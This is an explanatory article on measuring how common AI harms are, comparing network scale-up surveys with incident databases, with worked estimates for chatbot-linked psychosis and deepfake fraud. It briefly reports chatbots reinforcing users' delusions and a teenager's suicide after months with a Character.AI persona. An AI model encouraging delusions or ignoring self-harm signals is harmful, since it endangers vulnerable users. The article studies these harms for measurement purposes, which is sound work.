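# Network scale-up surveys for estimating how common AI harms are

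## How a scale-up survey turns acquaintances into a rate

The network scale-up method estimates the size of a group that is hard to count directly. Interviewers ask a sample of the general public how many members of the group they know, and work out how many people each respondent knows in total. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the respondents' acquaintances, it should make up about one in a thousand of the population. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and three colleagues introduced the idea in 1989 to estimate deaths in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. Researchers have since used it to estimate the number of heroin users, rape victims, children who had choked and people in forced labour. Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski (2026), in *From hidden populations to social structure*, found 301 publications on the method and the kind of data it uses.

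Chatbot-linked crises and deepfake fraud raise the same counting problem. A chatbot-linked crisis is a psychotic, manic or suicidal episode in which use of an AI chatbot appears to have played a part. ChatGPT users describe delusions linked to the chatbot in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Such delusions can grow when a chatbot encourages grandiose or paranoid ideas. Psychologists are pressing for safeguards, according to the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026). Deepfake fraud uses AI-made voice, images or video to impersonate someone. Cloned voices and faked video are making financial scams more convincing while older Americans' losses grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026).

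The public mostly hears of both harms case by case, through news stories, complaints and lawsuits. These cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows what fraction of all cases they make up or how many people they arose among. If reports double in a year, the harm may have doubled, or victims may have become more willing to come forward. For scams in general, the gap between reported and estimated losses can be wide. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) put reported losses at a record 15.9 billion dollars, compared with estimates of more than 500 billion dollars a year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same scams, but a thirtyfold difference makes the reported total nearly useless as a measure of how common fraud is.

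Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them, or 0.013%. Because this count has a denominator, it gives a rate, though only for patients at one institution. The rate is probably too low even for them because, as Lee points out, chatbot use appears in the notes only if somebody asks about it.

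Prevalence is the share of people affected at a given time, and incidence is the rate of new cases over a period. A fraud may be over in an afternoon, so incidence is the natural measure. A psychotic episode can last for months, so both measures make sense, but measuring incidence requires deciding what counts as a new case. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of cases in the Vanderbilt study involved patients in their first episode of psychosis, but a relapse in a patient with a long history could be counted as new or not. In a scale-up survey, the wording of the question determines what is measured. "How many people do you know who lost money to a deepfake in the past 12 months?" yields something close to annual incidence. Replacing "in the past 12 months" with "ever" gives the share of people who have at some point been victims, which is a much larger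 number.

### The basic estimator

The derivation needs one assumption, that each person's acquaintances are a miniature of the country. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, write it as an equality of two proportions:

cases a respondent knows ÷ people the respondent knows = group size ÷ population

Researchers can get three of these four quantities. The respondent reports the number of cases, a census gives the population, and researchers can estimate how many people the respondent knows, which is called personal network size (or degree, in statistics). They can then calculate the fourth quantity, group size, with simple arithmetic.

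A single respondent is of little use when the harm is rare, because the answer will nearly always be zero. So researchers combine many respondents, and there is more than one way to do it. They can compute a proportion for each respondent and average the proportions, or they can add up all the cases, add up all the acquaintances, and divide once. Take two respondents who each know one victim, one with 100 acquaintances and the other with 1,900. Averaging their proportions gives about 0.53%. Pooling gives 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%. Averaging lets the respondent with the small network dominate the result, and pooling does not. The pooled version became the standard one, known as the basic scale-up estimator:

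group size = (total cases reported ÷ total acquaintances) × population

The result is an ordinary sample proportion, except that the sample is the respondents' acquaintances rather than the respondents. Several respondents may report the same victim without distorting the estimate, because each of them also counts that person as an acquaintance.

The estimate depends on the survey's tie definition, which specifies what counts as knowing someone. The usual definition in the United States, given in McCormick and Zheng's *Network-Based Methods for Accessing Hard-to-Reach Populations Using Standard Surveys*, requires that the two people know each other by sight or by name, that the respondent could contact the other person, that the person lives in the country, and that they have had some contact in the past two years. A looser definition raises both the number of cases and the number of acquaintances,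 so Bernard, Hallett and colleagues, who include the method's inventors, thought in *Counting hard-to-count populations* that the choice might matter only modestly. Later work cited by Lubbers and colleagues found that it matters a good deal. One plausible reason is that close friends hear about things that distant acquaintances do not, so the two totals need not rise in proportion.

### How many people does a respondent know?

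Few people can say how many people they know. They can say how many people they know called Nicole. A probe group is a group whose true size is on record, such as people with a given first name, and researchers use it to estimate personal network size:

personal network size = population × (probe members known ÷ total probe membership)

Bernard and colleagues give the example of an Egyptian who knows five men named Ahmed. Egypt had about 2 million Ahmeds among some 90 million people, so the respondent knows about one in 400,000 Egyptians, or 225 people. An estimate from a single name is very rough. On the figures McCormick and Zheng use, an American who knows two of the country's 358,000 Nicoles would have 1,560 acquaintances, and knowing only one Nicole would halve that estimate.

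Asking about many groups gives a more precise estimate of how many people a respondent knows. Bernard and colleagues recommend at least 20 groups. The precision depends on the share of the population that the groups cover together. For a respondent who knows 750 people, McCormick and Zheng calculate a standard error of about 250 from one question about women who gave birth in the past year. Adding questions about people with a twin, people with diabetes and men named Michael reduces it to about 100. The gains shrink once the groups cover about a fifth of the population.

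The choice of groups matters as well as their number. A 30-year-old woman knows more new mothers than her network size alone would predict, and an 80-year-old man knows fewer, so a survey that relied on new mothers would overestimate her network and underestimate his. Fairly rare first names work better because people learn each other's names early, and researchers can choose a set of names whose holders match the country's population in age and sex. Lubbers and colleagues warn that even then, a list of mostly native names will make migrants' networks look too small.

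The alternative is the summation method, in which respondents say how many people they know in each of a list of settings, such as family, neighbours and workmates, and researchers add up the answers. It needs no official statistics, and Bernard and colleagues suggest that respondents may find it easier. But a workmate who lives next door gets counted twice, people in a forgotten setting aren't counted, and the method offers no statistical basis for estimating the total's uncertainty.

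### A worked example

In a country of 50 million people where the probe groups have 500,000 members in total, a respondent who knows 6 of those members has an estimated network of 50 million × 6 ÷ 500,000, or 600 people. If 1,000 respondents have networks of that size on average, they have 600,000 acquaintances in total. If they report 60 acquaintances who suffered a chatbot-linked crisis in the past year, the rate is 60 in 600,000, or 1 in 10,000, and the estimate for the whole country is 5,000 people.

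To get the standard error of that figure, Laga and colleagues multiply the population by the group size, divide by the total number of acquaintances, and take the square root. The result here is about 650, so chance alone would give a range of roughly 3,700 to 6,300. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the network sizes as known and the miniature-country assumption as true. Feehan and Salganik (2016), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, tested the usual intervals on three real surveys and found that they contain the true value less often than they should.

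The estimated rate also depends directly on network size, and published estimates of network size differ. *When Networks Speak Volumes* (Lubbers, Molina and Valenzuela, 2019) compiles earlier figures and adds new ones for Spain. *Who's in your extended network?* (Völker, Hofstra and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for the Netherlands, and the Pew Research Center has published an American average from a 2010 survey.

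| Population | Method | Mean | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 2001 | Probe groups | 291 | – | Lubbers and colleagues |
| Same American data, reanalysed 2006 | Probe groups | 750 | 610 | Lubbers and colleagues |
| Same American data, reanalysed 2010 | Probe groups | 611 | 472 | Lubbers and colleagues |
| United States, 2010 | Probe groups | 634 | – | Pew Research Center |
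| Iran, published 2010 | Probe groups | 303 | – | Lubbers and colleagues |
| Same Iranian sample | Summation | 125 | – | Lubbers and colleagues |
| Spain, 2014–15 | Probe groups | 657 | 531 | Lubbers and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 2021 | Probe groups | 518 | 446 | Völker and colleagues |

Some of this spread is real, and some comes from different tie definitions. The differences among the American rows are harder to explain, because three teams started from the same interviews and got averages between 291 and 750. In the worked example, the same 60 reports would imply about 10,300 crises with the lower average and about 4,000 with the higher one. Network size also varies widely from person to person. The middle half of Spaniards had networks of between about 330 and 820, and a few had several thousand acquaintances. A scale-up study needs only the average, which is much easier to estimate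 than the size of any one person's network.

### What the estimate assumes

The basic estimator is right if people mix at random and respondents know everything relevant about their acquaintances and report it accurately. None of these assumptions is quite true.

When people don't mix at random, some respondents are more or less likely than others to know members of the group, which is called a barrier effect. For example, victims of a scam aimed at pensioners will mostly know other pensioners. Much of this effect averages out in a sample that represents the whole country, but not in one that misses the pensioners.

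Transmission error is undercounting that occurs because respondents do not know that an acquaintance belongs to the group. For example, a man who wired his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may tell nobody. A group's visibility is the share of a member's acquaintances who know of the membership, and the basic estimator implicitly sets it at 100%.

Recall error occurs when respondents misreport how many members of a group they know. They often have only about 30 seconds to search their memory, and Laga and colleagues say that people consistently report too few members of large groups and too many of small ones. Both tendencies would push up the estimate for a rare AI harm, because forgetting members of large probe groups makes respondents' networks look smaller than they are, and over-reporting a small group adds cases. Laga and colleagues distinguish recall error from response bias,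 in which respondents deliberately hide what they know, as some do when interviewed at home about sex work.

Feehan and Salganik were the first to treat two further problems formally. Members of the group may have unusually small or large networks, which makes a random respondent less or more likely to know them. Respondents may also report acquaintances who were never in the group. Earlier scale-up research concentrated on the cases that respondents miss and seems not to have considered the ones they invent or misjudge.

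### The identity behind the estimate

Feehan and Salganik start from the fact that every report someone makes about a member of the group is also a report that a member receives, so the total made equals the total received. Dividing that total by the average number of reports each member receives gives the number of members. In the worked example, 60 reports from 1,000 people would become 3 million if interviewers questioned all 50 million people. If 600 people would report each victim, there are 5,000 victims. If only 300 would, because the other 300 never heard about the harm, there are 10,000.

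The basic estimator divides by the wrong thing, in other words. It uses the number of people an average member of the population knows, where it needs the number of people who would report an average member of the group. Feehan and Salganik break the difference into three ratios, and in an appendix they add a fourth for false reports. Put together:

true size = basic estimate × η ÷ (φ × δ × τ)

The frame population in the definitions below means everyone the survey could have interviewed, which usually means adults.

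| Factor | Definition | Effect on the basic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Frame ratio (φ) | Average ties from a frame member to the rest of the frame ÷ average ties from a member of the whole population to the frame | Too high if φ is above 1 |
| Degree ratio (δ) | Average ties from a group member to the frame ÷ average ties from a frame member to the rest of the frame | Too low if δ is below 1 |
| True positive rate (τ) | Frame members' correct reports of group members ÷ all ties between the frame and the group | Too low if τ is below 1 |
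| Precision of reports (η) | Correct reports ÷ all reports | Too high if η is below 1 |

The true positive rate measures visibility through respondents' answers, so it also falls when they know about a case but don't report it. There is no separate factor for uneven mixing, because the total isn't affected if some adults know many victims and others know none, as long as every adult has a known chance of selection. Mixing does affect the degree ratio when it leaves the group with fewer ties to the people interviewers can reach.

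That last point applies to teenagers in crisis over a chatbot, since an adult can report a nephew whom no interviewer would be allowed to call, and the identity still holds. But teenagers probably know fewer adults than adults do, so the degree ratio would be below 1 and the basic estimate too low. The frame ratio is easier to deal with, because it disappears if the survey estimates only the ties among adults and multiplies by the adult population, as Feehan and Salganik recommend.

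Suppose, for illustration, that half of victims' ties produce a report, victims know 80% as many people as others do, three quarters of the reports are correct, and the frame ratio is 1. The multiplier is then 0.75 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or about 1.9, which raises the estimate of 5,000 to roughly 9,400. Feehan and Salganik found errors at least this large in simulated populations of 5,000 people. With half the population in the frame, half the ties reported and fairly strong segregation, the basic estimator gave an average estimate of about 50 group members when the true number was 150.

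The errors can also cancel. If respondents hear of only half the real crises among their acquaintances, and half the crises they report are not real, the multiplier is 1 and the basic estimate is correct. The answers alone could not distinguish that survey from one in which respondents knew of every real crisis among their acquaintances and reported all of them and no false ones.

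## The case for counting AI harms through acquaintances

The scale-up method began with the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which left no reliable list of its victims. The authorities seemed paralysed for hours and days, and residents had to step in, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Huge ’85 Earthquake Jolted Mexico Into Preparedness*. The Italian study protocol *Using Social Networks to Estimate the Number of COVID-19 Cases* notes that the official registry lacked reports of many deaths. The death toll is still disputed, with figures ranging from about 6,000 to more than 10,000.

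Bernard and his colleagues Eugene Johnsen, Peter Killworth and Scott Robinson asked survey respondents whether they knew anyone who had died. They divided the answers by the size of the respondents' networks and averaged the results, Lubbers and colleagues report. The estimate could include an unregistered death, as long as someone who knew the victim was alive to report it.

The weak point was network size, for which the team proposed using an average from earlier research, while warning that "personal network size is not a constant". The inventors later measured network size in the survey itself. *Comparing two methods for estimating network size* (McCarty, Killworth and colleagues, 2001) found that probe groups and the summation method gave almost the same American average. This agreement looked reassuring, but later reanalyses more than doubled the probe-group figure.

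Researchers have since used the method when ordinary data collection was impossible or too slow. Lubbers and colleagues cite estimates of COVID-19 cases early in the pandemic and of people killed or displaced by Russia's war on Ukraine. Researchers studying AI harms face a similar problem, since they have no registry and the technology changes faster than most official surveys. The review's recent examples include cybercrime but no AI harms.

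### What advocates say the method adds

Respondents don't have to confess anything. Answering "How many people do you know who have paid for sex?" incriminates neither the respondent nor any identifiable acquaintance. This made the method especially popular in Iran, where researchers used it to count abortions, extramarital sex and drug use that people would not admit to in a direct survey. Iranian studies made up 35 of the 96 publications that Lubbers and colleagues found for 2014 to 2019. Someone who lost money to a voice-cloning scam may be just as reluctant to tell an interviewer. But the method only helps when victims tell friends what they wouldn't tell an interviewer.

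The method can also count people whom interviewers won't reach, including the dead. A person having a psychotic episode is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and may be in hospital. *Estimating death rates in complex humanitarian emergencies using the network survival method* describes an extension to mortality, in which interviewers ask about acquaintances who died in a given period and the usual division gives a death rate. In Brazil the results came close to official death records. Lubbers and colleagues think deaths suit the method unusually well because they are highly visible. Researchers have already used a single question of this kind to study how many Americans know someone who died by suicide. Chatbot-linked suicides would be harder to count, because friends will usually hear of the death but may never learn about the conversations that came before it.

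A third advantage is that one survey can cover many harms. Most of the effort goes into measuring network size, which takes about 20 probe questions. After that, each extra harm needs only one more question. A Ukrainian survey in 2020 asked 10,000 people about 55 groups, and Lubbers and colleagues found more than 800 different groups across the surveys they reviewed. They also mention two large surveys that collected such data in 2025, one in the United States and one with 6,000 respondents in Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Adding a question about deepfake fraud to a survey like these would have taken very little extra effort.

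Asking about several harms at once also lets researchers compare them. If a survey overestimates network size by 30%, it understates every rate by the same factor, so the ratio between two rates is still right. Researchers could therefore learn that voice-clone fraud is five times as common as chatbot-linked crises even if they trusted neither figure on its own. They could also track changes from year to year, provided that the wording stays the same and friends remain equally likely to find out. That last condition is doubtful for chatbot-linked crises, because news coverage could lead people to recognise cases they would have overlooked the year before, and reports would rise even if the harm had not.

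Public-health researchers have lost enthusiasm for the method since about 2019, after several critical reviews, and many now prefer alternatives such as capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between separate lists. Lubbers and colleagues reply that the critics mostly judged old versions of the method, which didn't correct for well-known biases. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the newer versions work. A statistical model can correct for cases that friends never hear about, but the correction is only as good as the outside data on how many such cases there are, as Lubbers and colleagues acknowledge of one leading model. They call for a proper comparison between up-to-date versions and the alternatives.

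### The gain for rare harms

The strongest argument for the method is that each interview provides information about many people. Suppose a harm strikes 1 person in 10,000 each year. Researchers who interview 2,000 people should expect to find an average of 0.2 victims. About 82% of such surveys would find none, and those researchers could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1 in 670. If each respondent knows 600 people and hears of every case among them, the same 2,000 interviews cover 1.2 million acquaintances and should produce 120 reports, as many as researchers would expect from interviewing 1.2 million people about themselves. Chance alone would then give a range of about 1 in 12,100 to 1 in 8,400.

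The gain survives even if friends miss most cases, as long as the harm is not too rare:

| True rate | Victims among 2,000 respondents | Reports if friends know of every case | Reports if friends know of 1 case in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 12 | 1.2 |

If a harm affects 1 person in 100, a direct survey of ordinary size is already informative, so there is less reason to accept the extra assumptions of a scale-up survey. When a harm affects 1 in 100,000 people, even a scale-up survey is informative only if friends know about most cases or the sample is much larger.

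Careless answers also distort a scale-up survey less than a direct one. In any large survey, a few people tick the wrong box or make something up. If 1 respondent in 200 reports a case that never happened, a survey of 2,000 people will contain 10 false cases. In the direct survey, these would be added to the 0.2 real ones and make the harm look about 50 times as common as it is. In the scale-up survey, they would be added to 120 real reports and raise the estimate by 8%. The scale-up survey has this advantage only for errors that respondents make once each, such as a slip of the mouse. If respondents misjudge their acquaintances, the errors grow with the number of acquaintances, as the real cases do.

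More reports make an estimate more precise but not necessarily more accurate. If friends hear of only half the cases, the 2,000 interviews produce 60 reports and an estimate of 1 in 20,000, with a sampling range of roughly 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 15,500. The true rate of 1 in 10,000 is well outside that range. Researchers who run a direct survey and find no cases can at least see how uncertain their estimate is.

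### Questions about other people's losses

Fraud researchers already ask people about their acquaintances. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) draws on an American survey in which respondents reported whether anyone they knew had ever been the target of a romance, grandparent, government impostor or census scam and, if so, whether that person had lost money. The study uses the answers to score respondents' own vulnerability, but with small changes the same questions could help count victims.

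Researchers would have to replace "ever" with a time limit and add probe questions to measure network size. A yes-or-no answer would do in place of a count, provided the harm is rare. If everyone knows about 600 people and cases are scattered at random, the share of respondents who know at least one victim is:

share answering yes = 1 − e^(−600 × rate)

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 6% of respondents would say yes, and hardly any of them would know a second victim, so asking how many victims they know would add almost nothing. At 1 in 100, more than 99% would say yes, and the answers would be nearly useless because a rate of 1 in 50 would produce almost the same result.

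For *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*, Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 11,953 Americans about how common consumer cybercrime was, how much money it cost and whether some groups suffered more than others. They also investigated whether social reporting, in which respondents describe what has happened to people they know, could improve the measurement of cybercrime. Researchers had already used it to measure physical crime. Lubbers and colleagues class the study as a use of the scale-up method and note that it counted only adult acquaintances.

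The sample is large for this field, where most surveys have 1,000 to 4,000 respondents. But if a type of fraud affects 1 person in 10,000, even 11,953 interviews should find only about one victim. If each respondent has 600 acquaintances, the same interviews could produce more than 700 reports of victims. For common cybercrimes, a sample this large includes many direct victims, so a survey like the one by Breen and colleagues is a good way to test the method. Researchers can compare what respondents say about themselves with what they say about acquaintances, and then decide how far to trust the answers about acquaintances for crimes too rare to measure directly.

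### A survey of blog readers

In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied much the same arithmetic to chatbots in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, without mentioning the scale-up literature. He surveyed his readers without telling them the subject in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part, and got 4,156 responses. He asked whether anyone close to the respondent had shown signs of AI psychosis, defining "close" as the respondents themselves, their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends. Of those who answered, 1.7% said yes and 98.1% said no.

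Some respondents knew of more than one case, and the total came to 77. Alexander assumed that the average respondent had 50 family members and co-workers. Adding 100 friends made 150 people. The 4,156 respondents therefore had 623,400 people close to them, and 77 cases among them is about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, he would have expected about half a case if he had asked respondents only about themselves.

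He also asked for descriptions, and 66 were clear enough to classify. Six did not seem psychotic to him, for example because they involved someone who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 into four categories:

- 19 people had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, before the chatbot came into it.
- 19 had no such history but did have a major risk factor, such as use of psychosis-inducing drugs or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
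- 16 had no known risk factor and had become somewhat eccentric, for instance by deciding that the AI had "awoken", but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed to be clinically psychotic.

Alexander based a strict estimate on the last category. It contained a tenth of the 60 cases, so he took a tenth of his rounded rate to get 1 in 100,000 a year.

He gave no margins of error. The table below adds them, assuming that cases occur independently and that each respondent has exactly 150 close people. Each row's rate is its number of cases divided directly by 623,400, so descriptions too vague to classify count only in the first row.

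| Cases counted | Number | Rate | 95% sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 77 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 10,300 to 1 in 6,500 |
| The 60 he classified | 60 | 1 in 10,400 | 1 in 13,600 to 1 in 8,100 |
| No earlier psychotic illness, with a risk factor or now psychotic | 25 | 1 in 24,900 | 1 in 38,500 to 1 in 16,900 |
| No risk factor, now psychotic | 6 | 1 in 104,000 | 1 in 283,000 to 1 in 48,000 |

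The loose estimate is fairly stable against chance, but a handful of descriptions either way would change the strict one a great deal. The strict estimate also depends on what respondents happened to mention, since a friend with no known history of mental illness may have one that the respondent never heard about. It is also an odd measure of harm, because it leaves out vulnerable people. Counts of heatwave deaths include the elderly, and a chatbot that triggers psychosis in a vulnerable person has harmed that person. The 19 people with an earlier psychotic illness are harder to judge, because some of them might have relapsed anyway.

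A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a ratio of 16 eccentrics to 6 psychotics is about what one would expect if AI psychosis were the far end of a long tail of odd beliefs. If so, the loose rate depends heavily on where respondents draw the line, which the question didn't specify.

### How well the estimate stands up

The assumed figure of 150 close people seems the least reliable part of the calculation, since few people could list their 100 closest friends. Alexander tested it by asking how many of the people close to respondents had an identical twin or were named Michael. Using the same figure, he estimated rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, compared with known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

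These two checks are effectively probe groups, so they can also be used to adjust the estimate. If the shortfall comes from the assumed network size, the twin figure implies that respondents were reporting on about 112 people each, and the Michael figure implies about 138. The loose rate then rises to 1 in 6,100 or 1 in 7,500. Two probe groups are far fewer than the recommended 20, and the twin figure is especially imprecise because the percentages were rounded to one decimal place. Still, the checks make it unlikely that 150 is wrong by a factor of three. They can't detect hidden cases, because people nearly always know a close friend's first name but may well not know about a friend's delusion.

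Alexander concedes the point about hidden cases and limits the figure to psychosis severe enough for friends to notice. That is reasonable, but friends must also know about the chatbot use. Someone whose brother is in hospital with mania may not know that he spent the preceding weeks talking to ChatGPT, and would then answer no. Limiting the question to close people should reduce this problem, but each respondent then reports on about 150 people instead of the 600 that an ordinary scale-up survey would cover.

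He also considered whether several respondents with overlapping circles might have reported the same case, but thought this unlikely because his readers come from all over the world. Overlap would not bias the rate, but it would make the sampling ranges too narrow. If two respondents had reported each case, the margin of error on the loose estimate would be about 40% wider.

The conversion to a yearly rate is less reliable. The question didn't specify a time period, and Alexander treated the answers as one year's cases because chatbots had been popular for only "a year or so". But ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022, well over two years before the survey. If the 77 cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 16,000.

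The remaining possible source of bias is the readers themselves, who are richer, better educated and keener on AI than the public. Alexander thought these differences might push the rate in either direction and judged it "a wash", adding that readers' friends and families are probably more ordinary than the readers are. He found no difference between Americans and others, but with only 77 cases, even split equally between the two groups, he could easily have missed a rate 50% higher in one of them. The comparison also can't show how the blog's readers differ from the public, because both groups read the blog.

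One more survey question could have replaced much of this guesswork. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had never used ChatGPT said the survey should have asked how many of each respondent's friends and acquaintances had used a chatbot. The commenter would have answered "none". With these answers, Alexander could have estimated the rate among chatbot users and multiplied it by the share of the public who use chatbots. If, say, 80% of the people close to his readers used chatbots and 40% of the public did, the national rate would be half his estimate, assuming the risk per user is the same.

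He intended the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, at a time when he knew of no other attempt. No single objection here changes it by as much as a factor of ten, but several of them lower it. Counting only the 60 classified cases, spreading them over two years and halving the rate to account for heavier chatbot use gives about 1 in 42,000 a year, roughly a quarter of his rounded figure. Cases that friends never noticed, or never connected with a chatbot, would raise the rate by an amount that can't be estimated from his survey.

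## The case for collecting incident reports

An incident database collects reported AI harms, mostly from news stories and public submissions. It describes each case in more detail than Alexander's survey, which gave only a line or two per case, but it doesn't provide a rate as the survey did. Incident databases are modeled on aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of crashes and the whole industry learns from them. According to Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database so that AI developers could learn from one another's failures in the same way.

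### How a case gets into a database

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors check whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and group articles about the same event into one incident. Some incidents have only one article, and one has 58. Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents in March 2025, and incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

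A fairly small group of people supplies most of the articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send stories they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and a language model sorts each cluster into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) or unrelated news. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. But the monitor looks for related articles only within a four-day window, so it may count a case again if a newspaper returns to it months later,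 for example when a lawsuit begins. Mengesha and colleagues also found that it includes articles about trends that don't describe a specific event.

The gap between the two databases varies by subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. That is a ratio of 24 to 1, compared with about 6 to 1 for incidents of all kinds. The team removed duplicates, so the split partly depends on which database each shared case was counted under.

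Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists, and it works best when the lists are independent. Both databases rely on the news, so a case that appears in one is more likely to appear in the other, and the estimated total would be too low.

### What a report can show

The best argument for collecting reports is that they can show how a harm came about. Jiao and colleagues, for example, examine the suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months in a relationship with a Character.AI persona. The product had no procedure for passing a user who mentioned self-harm to crisis support. They argue that a filter that checked messages one at a time could have missed the danger, because no single message had to break a safety rule. A developer can act on these details, which a survey answer such as "I know one person" doesn't provide.

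Reports can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to ask about. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two incidents in which scammers reportedly used AI-generated pictures of Florida families' missing dogs to ask for vet's fees. A scale-up survey has to name the harm in advance, and probably nobody would have written a question about this one before the first case. Reports often identify the product as well. One entry concerns a Californian whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before a suicide attempt, and few survey respondents would know which model an acquaintance had been using.

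Critics reply that news stories contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. The database's editors have tried to add statements from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began have one. Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its aviation model and find it more useful for studying who takes responsibility after something goes wrong. Even sorting cases by cause is difficult. Two members of the child-incident study team classified the same 150 cases and agreed only moderately on what had failed, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

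A final argument is that reports set a lower bound on the number of harms, because the recorded cases happened. Double counting weakens this argument, as does the word "alleged" in the definition, since some recorded cases may not have happened. Mengesha and colleagues think underreporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. That seems right for deepfake fraud, but a lower bound can be too far below the true number to be useful.

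### Separating use from danger

McGregor is also one of the co-authors of the framework by Mengesha and colleagues, which tries to get more out of these databases than a raw count. They start from the observation that a count mixes three things:

recorded cases = share of cases reported × amount of use × harm per use

Comparing two years helps to separate them, because the same equation holds for growth:

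growth in recorded cases = growth in share reported × growth in use × growth in harm per use

If the share of cases reported stays the same, reports grow at the same rate as the harm. A database that records 1 case in 1,000 every year will still get twice as many reports when the harm doubles, even if nobody knows the share.

Analysts first write a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately. Official records are the best source. Failing that, analysts can set bounds, for example by taking recorded incidents as the minimum and a broader category of harm as the maximum. If even that is impossible, they ask experts. When the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. The two trends then place the harm in one of four categories:

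| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

"Mitigating" doesn't mean that fewer people are harmed. If use triples and harm per use falls by a third, the number of victims doubles.

The framework works best for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. News coverage did not reflect the near doubling in reported crashes. In an April 2026 version of the paper, they searched the AI Incident Database and found four matching incidents in each year. Most of the extra crashes damaged only property, which may be why few made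 the news.

### When attention shifts

The argument for trends depends on the share of harms reported staying constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half of all cases get through each step, 1 in 64 cases becomes an entry. If the rate at each step rises to 60%, about 1 in 21 does, and the count triples even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

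News coverage could easily affect several steps in the reporting process at once. After a widely reported suicide, more relatives may search a dead person's chat history, more lawyers may take such cases and more newspapers may cover them. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the reporting share is often unstable, and suggest checking Google search trends for bursts of public attention. Analysts can use this check to spot a problem, but not to work out how large a correction to make.

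Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database includes. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them about Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there prompted editors to search older local coverage, and warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency.

The same batch contains 11 incidents involving chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. At least eight took place in 2024 or 2025. A count of the 2025 cases made in early 2026 would have missed most of these, so the database will tend to undercount incidents in its latest year.

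Ordinary cybercrime allows a direct test, because surveys can measure both how many people become victims and how many of them report it. For *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026), Voce and Morgan used an online survey of 10,593 adults, conducted between May and July 2025. The respondents belonged to commercial panels that anyone can join, and the researchers used quotas and weights to match the population. Voce and Morgan compared the results with those of a similar survey of 10,335 people a year earlier. Multiplying the share of people who were victims by the share of victims who made an official report shows what should have happened to the number of reports:

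| Crime | Victims, 2024 → 2025 | Victims who reported it | Change in victims | Implied change in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity crime | 22.1% → 20.4% | 10.3% → 13.0% | −8% | +17% |
| Malware | 20.8% → 21.4% | 9.5% → 7.0% | +3% | −24% |
| Online abuse | 27.1% → 24.6% | 10.3% → 11.7% | −9% | +3% |
| Fraud and scams | 9.7% → 11.1% | 12.5% → 13.7% | +14% | +25% |

An analyst who saw only the reports would have concluded that identity crime was increasing when it had become less common, and that malware had fallen sharply when its rate had barely changed. The changes in reporting for online abuse and fraud were small enough to be chance, but those for identity crime and malware were not. These crimes are familiar and have an established reporting system. The share of chatbot-linked crises that people report has probably changed much more, since few people had heard of such crises before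 2025.

### What the framework finds for self-harm and deepfakes

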